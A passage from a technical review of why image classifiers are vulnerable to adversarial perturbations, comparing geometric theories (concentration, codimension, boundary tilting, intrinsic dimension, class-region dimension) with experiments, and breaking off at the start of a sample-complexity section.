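A box around a class is flat in some directions, and so has no volume, unless there are more images than features. At 96×96 pixels, each image has 27,648 features, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The 300 originals span at most 299 directions, so the box's width in the other 27,000 or so depends on the choice of alterations. They describe the extra images as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class.

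Having barely more images than features also makes a box too thin in its narrowest directions. By a standard formula for random data, 30,000 independent samples would inflate λ by roughly 0.4 at 96×96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32×32, so part of the upward trend could come from the method. A curved or patchy class fills only part of its box, which causes an error in the other direction.

The value of λ also depends on the units, so λ alone isn't enough to call a class "small". With pixels from 0 to 255, every λ would fall by ln 255, or 5.54, and all the values in the table would be negative. The cube theorem fixes the scale at 0 to 1, so its bound is unaffected.

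Comparing a class with its whole collection removes the dependence on units. In VegSeed, the whole collection's λ rose by 1.88 between the smallest and largest images, compared with 2.11 for the average class. Most of the increase is therefore shared by all the images, probably because neighbouring pixels are so alike that extra ones add little variation. The gap between class and collection still widened, from 0.37 to 0.60 for VegSeed and from 0.11 to 0.24 for ResynthDB. But a class that fills a smaller share of the volume isn't necessarily farther from other classes, since its box could lie inside another's.

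These problems do not make the cube theorem applicable. To guarantee anything at an MSE of 0.0001, the theorem would need a λ of about 0.0003 or less, thousands of times smaller than the measured values. The problems matter more for the claim that robust classifiers exist, which depends on separation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and found no standard way to measure separation on a concrete dataset.

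Pal and colleagues argue that classes of natural images are separated because a small change to a picture of a dog does not make it look like a cat. They also treated the CIFAR-10 test images as if no other images existed, and calculated how much of each class could be kept at a given distance from the other classes. This test is too easy to pass, because a finite sample in high dimensions is nearly always sparse. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with spheres, the distance between even the closest random points was about seven times the distance from a typical point to the nearest error.

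### Measuring concentration directly

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated concentration from the images themselves. They asked how robust a classifier could be if it must get some share r of inputs wrong but may choose which ones. The unavoidable risk is

h(r, ε) = the smallest μ(E_ε) over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ r

where E is the set of errors and E_ε is that set expanded by ε. Finding one set that expands slowly is enough to show that the unavoidable risk is low.

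For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted how many held-out images were already errors or could be turned into errors by a change within the attack's limit. On CIFAR-10, the error set held 5.9% of the images, and 18.1% were in it or within 8/255 of it. For comparison with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had an ordinary error rate of 12.7%, they repeated the search with a larger error set. The estimated error rate under attack was 29%, while the network misclassified 53% of attacked images. On MNIST, the two figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%, so concentration seemed to account for most of that network's weakness.

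That apparent match came from a loose estimate. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for error sets that lie on one side of a flat boundary. They first tried the method on 784 independent, normally distributed features, for which the exact answer is known. With an error set covering half the data and changes of one standard deviation, the true risk is 84.13%, and they obtained 84.18%. The 2019 method could not find any set that expanded to less than 100%. On images, the new estimates were far lower:

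| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Size of the error set | Unavoidable risk, 2019 estimate | Unavoidable risk, 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

If a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 5% of images, a small attack can push few other images into the error set. Changing every pixel by up to 8/255 shifts an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only images just below the brightness cut-off are at risk. Photographs vary a great deal along a few directions like average brightness, whereas the geometric argument needs data that varies little in every direction compared with the length of the attack.

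Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead used image generators to derive limits on robustness to ℓ2 attacks. They also found a large gap between those limits and the robustness of the best trained models.

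#### Errors on ambiguous images

These estimates also cover classifiers that nobody would train. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two overlapping clouds of normally distributed points, one for each class. The error set that grows most slowly as nearby points are added is at the far edge of one cloud, where every neighbour has the same label and any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between the clouds, so many more inputs are close to an error.

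Zhang and Evans restricted the search to error sets of images that people find ambiguous. Their ambiguity score for an image is 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% choose "cat", the official label, and 20% choose "dog", the score is 0.5. Using many people's labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, they found that the images leading models misclassified scored much higher than randomly selected ones. Requiring a similar level of ambiguity in the error set gave a much lower limit on robustness. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. Their limit applies only to classifiers that make this kind of error, so it doesn't rule out a robust classifier that avoids it.

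All these direct estimates are for small images. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, none compares the same images at different resolutions, so they do not show whether concentration increases with d.

### What the failed premise leaves open

Robust classifiers for photographs remain possible, but they may be hard to find. Prescott and colleagues' slowly expanding error set defines a classifier that gives the true label everywhere outside that set, so building it would require already knowing the true labels. Similarly, the separation theorem's classifier needs the exact region that each class occupies. Pal and colleagues note that the regions for cats and dogs may be so complex that a network learns only a rough version, which is accurate on ordinary images but easy to attack.

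The study that found the cube theorem's guarantee to be empty still found that trained networks became easier to fool per pixel as resolution rose. The theorem therefore can't explain this trend, which may instead come from how networks learn or from some other property of the data. Ford and colleagues' argument about noisy images doesn't rely on the failed premise, but it doesn't explain why networks make so many errors on such images.

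## Directions in input space that the data does not use

Moving from a real image in nearly any direction in input space produces an image that a camera would not record. Several researchers attribute adversarial examples to this. Training fits a model to real inputs but does not correct it in directions along which those inputs never vary, so an attacker can move inputs in those directions. On this account, the vulnerability comes from the codimension (the input dimension d minus the dimension of the data manifold) rather than from d itself.

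### Weights that training never changes

Suppose a linear model has d features, but only the first one varies. The others are always zero, like the corner pixels of an MNIST digit. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so the weights on the other features keep their random starting values, which have a variance of 1/d under standard initialisation.

Take an input whose first feature is 1, and let the trained weight on that feature also be 1. The score is then 1. An unused weight has an average absolute size of √(2/(πd)), so all of them together add up to about √(2d/π). The smallest change per feature that brings the score to zero is therefore

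ε = 1 / (1 + √(2d/π))

Without the unused features, the attacker would have to change the first feature by 1. With 10,000 features, changing each by 0.012 is enough. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary hardly depends on d, as in the weak-features model. It stays near 0.71 because the weights have a Euclidean length of about √2.

There are two simple repairs. One is to start with smaller weights. If their variance is 1/d² instead of 1/d, the unused weights add up to about 0.8 at any d. The other is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. The loss keeps restoring the useful weight, but nothing restores the others. The last column of this table assumes that each of 50,000 steps shrinks the unused weights by 0.01%:

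| d | ε with standard initialisation | ε with a starting variance of 1/d² | ε with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

### Two-layer networks on a flat surface

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can also be attacked in directions the data does not use. Their data lies on a flat surface through the origin (a linear subspace) but can otherwise take any form, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. An attack at right angles to the surface moves the input farther from every real example of either class, so it cannot turn the input into a real example of the other class.

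With high probability, the part of the gradient that points off the surface has a length of at least

√(a · u / 2)

where a is the share of hidden neurons that are active for the input and u is the share of directions that the data does not use. If half the neurons are active, the bound is 0.35 when half the directions are unused and 0.50 when nearly all of them are. Photographs already leave nearly all directions unused at 32×32 pixels, so a higher resolution barely raises the bound. What changes is that the attacker can spread a change of the same length over more pixels.

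A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that one exists. The same off-surface direction works for every input, though the step length varies. The proof requires many more unused directions than neurons. For an input with 3,072 features, it allows at most eight hidden neurons, which they attribute to their method of proof. The constants are also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the score the other way, the proof guarantees an adversarial example within a distance of about 45 times the score, while a CIFAR-10 image with features of typical size 1 has a length of 55.

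Their experiment is more informative about practical sizes. They reduced MNIST to the 32 directions in which it varies most, kept it in its 784-dimensional space, and trained three-layer networks with first-layer starting weights of different sizes. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to off-surface and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks that stayed on the surface, as the theory predicts if leftover weights are responsible.

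#### Whether leftover weights matter after long training

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) objected in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this vulnerability comes from stopping training early. With the usual loss, the useful weights keep growing as training continues, while the leftover weights stay at their initial values. In the linear example with d = 10,000, training until the score is 10 instead of 1 raises the necessary ε from 0.012 to 0.11. With unlimited training, the leftover weights would stop mattering. But Melamed and colleagues point out that the loss falls so fast as the score rises that real training effectively stops well before then.

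Haldar and colleagues therefore looked for a vulnerability that survives full training. In their model, the data forms several clusters. Each cluster is flat and low-dimensional, and is shifted by its own small random offset in all directions, including those that the signal doesn't use. They assume that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles, that the centres' lengths grow as the square root of the intrinsic dimension, and that the noise is limited. Under these assumptions, a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained to convergence classifies new inputs correctly with high probability.

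The paper proves upper limits on the size of the attack needed to fool the model. For attacks that leave the data surface, the limit on ℓ2 length falls as the codimension g grows and then levels off, while the limit on the largest change to any one feature goes to zero, roughly as √(log g / g). For attacks that stay on the surface, the ℓ2 limit rises slightly and levels off, and the limit on the largest change to any one feature does not go to zero.

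This result depends on the offsets. All members of a cluster share the same offset, so the network can use it to recognise them, and the attack moves the input from the offsets of its own class towards those of the other. The offset is tiny in any single feature. The signal does not use these directions, but they carry weak evidence about the class, so this model closely resembles Tsipras and colleagues' model of many weak features. If the offsets were zero, only the leftover weights would remain.

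In simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 100, the attack sizes followed the predicted trends as the input dimension grew. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. Both methods reduce leftover starting weights but not weights learned from the offsets, so the simulations support Haldar and colleagues' explanation for data of this kind.

### Directions the data barely uses

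Real data doesn't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so training does adjust weights along them, but it may not adjust them well.

Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting concerns these directions. Suppose the data has a variance of 1 along one direction and a millionth of that along another. Turning a linear classifier's weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the first direction, toward the second, changes the label of only 0.2% of normally distributed inputs. The tilted classifier is almost as accurate but much easier to attack, because a typical input is now about six times closer to the boundary.

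Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin returned to their artificial images, in which one half is noise and the other half is black or white, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise. An SVM with a suitable penalty on large weights was mostly unaffected by the corrupted images and stayed robust. Without the penalty, it found a direction of low variance that separated even the corrupted training images. Its weight vector was then almost at right angles to the line joining the two class averages, and barely visible changes could make it misclassify images.

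The same pattern appeared on handwritten 3s and 7s. Weakening the penalty moved the weights into directions of lower variance, made adversarial changes fainter, and eventually increased test errors. But the weights never moved into directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because tilting the boundary that way does not help an SVM fit its training data. Boundary tilting is therefore a separate mechanism from leftover starting weights. It requires a little variance and a model that overfits, while leftover weights require directions with no variance and training that starts from random weights.

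Rescaling the features can make the penalty ineffective. Tanay and Griffin whitened the digits, a standard step that rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, and trained a penalised SVM on them. Its test error was 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel space was enough to make it misclassify a digit. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening had magnified it enormously.

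Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of tilting, but they proved their results only for linear classifiers. Their theory also gives no rate at which vulnerability grows with codimension, since a single direction of low variance is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

### Training points and the space around them

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, allowed the data surface to be curved and asked how well a training set represents the region around that surface. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the surface. This region has the full d dimensions, even if the surface has only two. Their simplified version of adversarial training guarantees correct answers only within a ball around each training point.

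They proved that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the neighbourhood that these balls cover shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. One test case has two parallel square planes, 20 units on each side and 2 units apart, with one class on each. With 450 training points and balls of radius 1, their formula limits the covered share to about 3.5/d. The balls cover the planes completely, but they cover at most about 3.5% of the neighbourhood for d = 100 and 0.35% for d = 1,000.

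This result overstates the problem, because in high dimensions almost all of the neighbourhood's volume lies at its outer edge, where only points almost directly above a training example are inside a ball. The balls may still cover every slightly smaller attack. For example, if every point on the planes is within 0.5 of a training example, the balls cover all attacks of length up to √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, whatever the number of features.

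In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, networks nevertheless became easier to fool with ℓ2 attacks as the number of unused dimensions (the codimension) rose. This held for ordinary networks trained on two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each, and for networks adversarially trained on the planes. Denser training data helped the adversarially trained networks, particularly at low codimension, but didn't make them fully robust. Since the guarantee for dense data doesn't depend on d, uncovered volume can't be the whole explanation. The networks must also have failed to learn the right answer throughout the balls.

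On the circles, they also measured the direction of FGSM attacks. At codimension 10, 97% of the attacks were within 10° of pointing straight off the surface, compared with about 41% of random directions. At codimension 500, the figure was 93%, but almost every random direction would also be within 10°, because only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle. The measurement is therefore good evidence at codimension 10 but almost none at 500.

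A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, withstood the attacks made for these networks at every codimension tested. For flat data, this is because a step of length h at right angles to the data adds h² to the squared distance from every training example, so the closest one stays closest. High codimension therefore makes a model more vulnerable only if its predictions can change in unused directions.

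### Attacks that stay on the data surface

Gilmer and colleagues used data on concentric spheres and restricted their attacks to those spheres. They still found errors close to typical inputs, so unused directions can't explain these errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the spheres were under-sampled, because even 50 million training points are sparse on a surface with 499 dimensions. On surfaces that they sampled densely, a network could classify every point correctly and still have adversarial examples just off the surface.

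The reply shows that off-surface attacks don't depend on errors on the surface, but not that real data resembles the circles more than the spheres. Even ten points along each axis of a 30-dimensional surface would take 10³⁰ examples, so photographs are under-sampled too.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) report in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples off the data surface and regarded those on it as ordinary generalisation errors. If that is right, on-surface attacks should become harder as accuracy improves, as they do on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. Off-surface attacks need not become harder, because a classifier can be correct everywhere on the surface and still misclassify points just off it. In Shamir and colleagues' own model, the decision boundary stays close to the data surface and bends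 around the classes in shallow dimples, so it lies close to every input.

Fawzi and colleagues' generator experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that both on-surface and off-surface attacks exist for images, but that on-surface attacks have to be much larger.

### When intrinsic dimension is the problem

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues instead attribute adversarial vulnerability to the number of directions that the data does use. They studied nearest-neighbour classifiers in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2017), then extended the analysis in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020) to searches that rank items by similarity to a query.

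Suppose the number of data points within a distance r of the query grows as r^m, where m is the local intrinsic dimension. The distance to the k-th nearest point then grows as k^(1/m). To move a point from rank k to a better rank j, an attacker has to push it towards the query by about

1 − (j/k)^(1/m)

of its original distance. Moving from 100th to first takes 60% of the distance when m = 5, 14% when m = 30 and 4.5% when m = 100. In high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so a small step overtakes many of them. The number of input features doesn't appear in the formula.

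The 2020 theorem stated that any slightly larger push is sure to succeed. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, showed that this is wrong, because the distances are random and the formula gives only a typical value. Under Furon's corrected distribution, a push of exactly the size given by the formula moves a point from 100th to first about 37% of the time. The dependence on m remains after the correction. Furon's distribution closely matched measurements on six large collections of image and web-search data, although it assumes independent distances and an attacker who can move a point straight towards the query. The points were feature vectors computed from the images or documents, so the results do not measure how many pixels an attacker would have to change. The estimated intrinsic dimension was only weakly related to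 the number of features.

The two accounts vary different things, so they can both be true. They disagree only about what happens when intrinsic dimension rises while the number of features stays the same:

| Change to the data | Codimension account | Amsaleg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More features, same intrinsic dimension | more vulnerable | no change |
| Same number of features, higher intrinsic dimension | less vulnerable | more vulnerable |

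Haldar and colleagues simulated the second case with 2,000 features, and their networks became more robust as intrinsic dimension rose. This doesn't refute Amsaleg and colleagues, who studied nearest neighbours rather than networks. Raising the intrinsic dimension in the simulation also moved the clusters farther apart, which makes any attack harder.

Photographs are a good test of the first row, because adding pixels can leave the intrinsic dimension almost unchanged, but a poor test of the codimension account's prediction in the second row. Raising the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 from 10 to 40 would reduce the share of unused directions only from 99.7% to 98.7%, too little to change Melamed and colleagues' bound noticeably. A better test needs data whose intrinsic dimension is a large fraction of its number of features, so that the share of unused directions can change substantially.

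### Adding unused directions to real images

Haldar and colleagues tested the first row by adding a grey border to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156 without adding information or changing the distance between any two images. As the border widened, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell and then levelled off, as their theory predicts. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks also fell. They found the same ℓ∞ trend on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

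Adding a border isolates the effect of codimension better than enlarging the picture does. But leftover weights are unlikely to be the cause in the convolutional layers, because those layers use the same weights on the border as on the digit. The border also gives the attacker new pixels to change, regardless of what the network has learned about them.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. One estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 28.9 to 31.3, while d rose 25-fold. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' account of gradient growth predicts the same result, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

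Such tests are still uncommon. Xiong and colleagues found that most formal work on data and robustness assumes simple artificial distributions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers rarely check the assumptions of geometric theories against real data.

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues argue in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that training with off-surface adversarial examples improves robustness, while training with on-surface ones improves accuracy on new data. They use this to explain why adversarial training makes image models more robust but less accurate on new data, whereas encoder-based models gain little robustness and lose little accuracy.

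## The dimension of the regions a network assigns to a class

The codimension account counts the directions that real data leaves unused. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead ask how many directions a trained network's own idea of a class takes up. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class c as

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

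where x is any grid of pixel values from 0 to 1, meaningful or not, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to c. In ordinary networks, they find, this region extends in nearly every direction of input space, while photographs of the class vary along only 10 or 20. Their hypothesis is that such a region passes close to every image, so a small step can carry any picture into any class. What matters for robustness would then be the dimension of this region, not the number of features or the intrinsic dimension of the data.

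### Sampling a region and estimating its dimension

To sample a region, the researchers start from an image of random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the class probability, clip any value that leaves the permitted range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting points in two ways.

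The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the cloud along its principal directions:

(sum of the λ's)² / (sum of the λ²'s)

Three directions with equal variance give a dimension of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2, because the direction with the largest variance dominates. Directions with very little variance barely affect the result.

The two-nearest-neighbours method (2NN), from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, the second distance is at least 2^(1/m) times the first for half of the points. A median ratio of 1.41 therefore implies two dimensions, 1.035 implies 20, and 1.0014 implies about 500. (The full method fits all the ratios, not just the median.)

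*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples heavily bias the participation ratio, and describes 2NN as often highly sensitive to noise. The number of samples 2NN needs also grows exponentially with the dimension. A trustworthy estimate should level off as samples are added, but Salvatore and colleagues report that theirs were still rising at a million samples, so they treat the 2NN figures for networks as lower bounds.

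### The measured dimensions

| Network | d | Participation ratio of the network's region | 2NN of the network's region | Participation ratio of photographs | 2NN of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32×32 | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |
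| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms, 224×224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

The CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. CLIP scores how well an image matches text, so the region for a prompt contains every image whose similarity to that prompt is at least 0.6. This threshold is strict, since real photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague prompt. A prompt of random letters nevertheless gave a region of the same dimension as a meaningful prompt, and the images sampled from both regions looked like static.

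Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robustness, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking based on ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250 and a 2NN estimate of about 150, still well above the figures for photographs. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

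Dimension also varied between classes within a network. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them showed recognisable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and no sample was recognisable.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a filled ellipsoid of dimension k, centred at a random point in the space of d features. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

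(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average, once squared. The ellipsoid has no width in d − k directions, so the whole difference remains there, which gives the first term. In the other k directions, the image lies about √(k/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid reaches out to about R. The second term is the square of any gap between them.

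For d = 3,072, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. The formula gives 510 for k = 10, which agrees with the first figure. At full dimension, the radii range evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3 and the formula gives only 11. Calculating the nearest point on the ellipsoid exactly gives about 52, so the reported 50 is correct for the model. The formula underestimates the distance because it treats a long, uneven shape as a sphere.

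A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1. An attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of at most 1.74, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times as far away as the attack can reach. The model reproduces the direction of the trend but does not account for adversarial perturbations too small to see.

A region must be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close to a random image. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions is at a squared distance of about 468 from a random image, almost as far as the ten-dimensional ellipsoid.

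Dividing the first term by d gives an MSE of (1 − k/d)/6, which depends only on k/d, the share of directions the region fills. If a region fills half of them, the MSE is about 0.083 at any resolution. Under this model, larger inputs are easier to attack per feature only if the regions fill a larger share of directions as d grows. The measurements do not show such an increase. The share is 99.6% for the CIFAR-10 network and at least 86% for the ImageNet network, where a million samples are too few to determine it precisely.

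#### Dimension and volume

The "exponential misalignment" of the title refers to volume. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not. But a region can have the same dimension as the whole image space and almost no volume. For example, the cube with sides of 0.9 has almost no volume, but its participation ratio is the full 3,072.

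The paper does not measure volume directly. It estimates the volume of the standard network's region by approximating the region as an ellipsoid, and chooses the radii of its own ellipsoid to match that estimate. An ellipsoid with those radii has more than 10²⁷⁰ times the volume of the cube that contains every possible image, so the approximation does not show the region's real volume.

Because of concentration of measure, a region could lie close to almost every image without filling much of the space, which would undercut the explanation.

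### Samples that stay close to the starting noise

The high dimensions of standard networks may mostly reflect the noise that the sampling starts from. For pure noise with d features and N samples, the participation ratio is about d·N/(d + N). With a million samples, that is about 3,063 for a CIFAR-10 image and 130,800 for a 224×224 photograph. These values are close to the dimensions reported for the standard CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-50.

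The paper's appendices support this reading. Samples from standard networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Their variance in most directions is around 0.1, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, for noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before the network influences it.

Early stopping would produce this result. In a standard network, the search reaches a probability of 0.9 after moving a squared distance close to zero, so nearly all the original noise remains in the sample. In the networks with the lowest-dimensional regions, the squared distance is about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images, so the sample need not retain much of the noise.

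This weakens one of the paper's two main tests. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that regions of lower dimension would lie farther from random images, and found a strong relationship of that kind. But when every search starts from noise, a short search will necessarily leave a high-dimensional cloud of points, so the dimension and the distance largely measure the same thing.

The estimated dimension of the same region would change if the searches started elsewhere. If equally short searches began from photographs of other classes, the samples would still be almost identical to those photographs, so their participation ratio would be about as low as that of photographs. Neither this estimate nor the original one would be the dimension of the whole region.

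#### What people would accept

The comparison with human perception has a similar problem. A network's region includes every input it assigns to the class, but for people the researchers used only photographs. Someone who sees a cat in a photograph still sees one after a little noise is added, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people call cats therefore has full dimension too.

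The participation ratio partly hides this, because it gives little weight to small variances. Suppose photographs of a class have a ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio to only about 13, while noise of 0.25 raises it to about 40. The human figure is probably well above 10, but nobody has measured it by the method used for the networks. The samples themselves are better evidence of a mismatch, because a person sees static in images that a network classifies as a cat or a truck with at least 90% confidence.

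### Measurements that do not start from noise

In one appendix, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for trucks, starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order. The confident regions of more robust networks therefore seem to lie farther from real images, even if the dimension estimates are unreliable.

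In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that altered the network's answer, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. It also stayed short along most random mixtures of those directions, so adversarial examples occupy broad, continuous areas rather than isolated pockets.

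Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. Training method affected the distance much more than architecture or ordinary accuracy. These results fit the idea of a large region near every image, but 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available. Paiton and colleagues also had to exclude directions in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel range. In some cases, these made up more than half of the directions sampled for the ordinary network.

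*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that shares two authors with the perceptual-manifold paper, used a different method to estimate the dimension of whole class regions. The method relies on the fact that two flat surfaces in d-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least d. In three-dimensional space, for example, two planes usually cross but two lines usually do not. The researchers took random flat slices through a training image from another class and searched each slice for an input to which the network gave the target class a probability of 50%. If 20-dimensional slices are just large enough to contain such an input reliably, then with d = 3,072 the region's effective dimension is about 3,072 − 20 = 3,052.

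For a well-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, the measured dimension of every class's region was above 3,000. This supports the claim that the regions are high-dimensional without relying on samples that resemble noise. The measure also depends on how wide the region looks from the starting image, so it isn't a pure count of directions.

However, networks with higher-dimensional class regions tended to perform better, and they withstood random noise and other image corruptions better. More training data and wider layers raised the dimension, while training on shuffled labels lowered it. Averaging several networks was an exception, since it improved performance but lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues measured robustness to corruptions, not to adversarial attacks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But if high-dimensional class regions also go with better accuracy, they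 can't be a defect in every respect.

### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust unless their regions shrink to something like the dimension of human concepts. Their evidence is the correlation across networks, but adversarial training could produce that correlation by itself. It reduces gradients, which makes a network harder to attack. With smaller gradients, a search from noise must also travel farther to reach a probability of 0.9, which lowers the measured dimension.

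A robust network's region looks smaller partly because the threshold is fixed at 0.9 and the network is less confident. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks, so the threshold excludes many of their correct answers.

A network's confidence can change without any change in its robustness. With two classes, the probability passes 0.9 when the score passes about 2.2. Halving every score does not change the network's decisions or its robust accuracy, but an input now needs an original score of about 4.4 to belong to the region, so the region shrinks and moves farther from other images.

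The sampling procedure also differed between networks. For some, mostly the more robust ones, the researchers had to add noise or momentum to the search, and for two combinations of network and class the search never succeeded. None of the networks had been trained to have low-dimensional regions, and the researchers counted this as support for their hypothesis. But for the same reason, the comparison cannot show how robust accuracy would change if someone lowered the dimension directly without changing the rest of the training.

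## How much data and how many parameters robustness needs as dimension grows

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can require many training examples and many parameters. In simple mathematical models, both requirements grow with d. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyzed the data requirement in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021) analyzed the parameter requirement in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*.

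### Learning from a single example

Schmidt and colleagues' main model has two classes, +1 and −1. Each feature is a mean plus independent, normally distributed noise. The mean has a magnitude of about 1 and opposite signs in the two classes. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, grows as d^(1/4), where d is the number of features.

The simplest learning method takes one example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the feature's true mean plus noise. Suppose every mean is +1 or −1, d is 10,000 and σ is 5, so a typical weight is mostly noise. On a new input, the noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the input, so their products largely cancel when summed. The true means contribute 10,000 to the score, while the noise typically shifts it by about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

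An attacker can exploit the noise in all the weights, because the worst-case change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 41,000 here, compared with 10,000 for exact weights, so a change of ε = 0.25 per feature reduces accuracy to chance. A classifier with exact weights would still be more than 99.9% accurate at ε = 0.8.

Averaging N examples divides the noise in the weights by √N. The noise falls to the size of the true means when N reaches σ², which grows as √d. With σ = 0.5·d^(1/4), the figures are:

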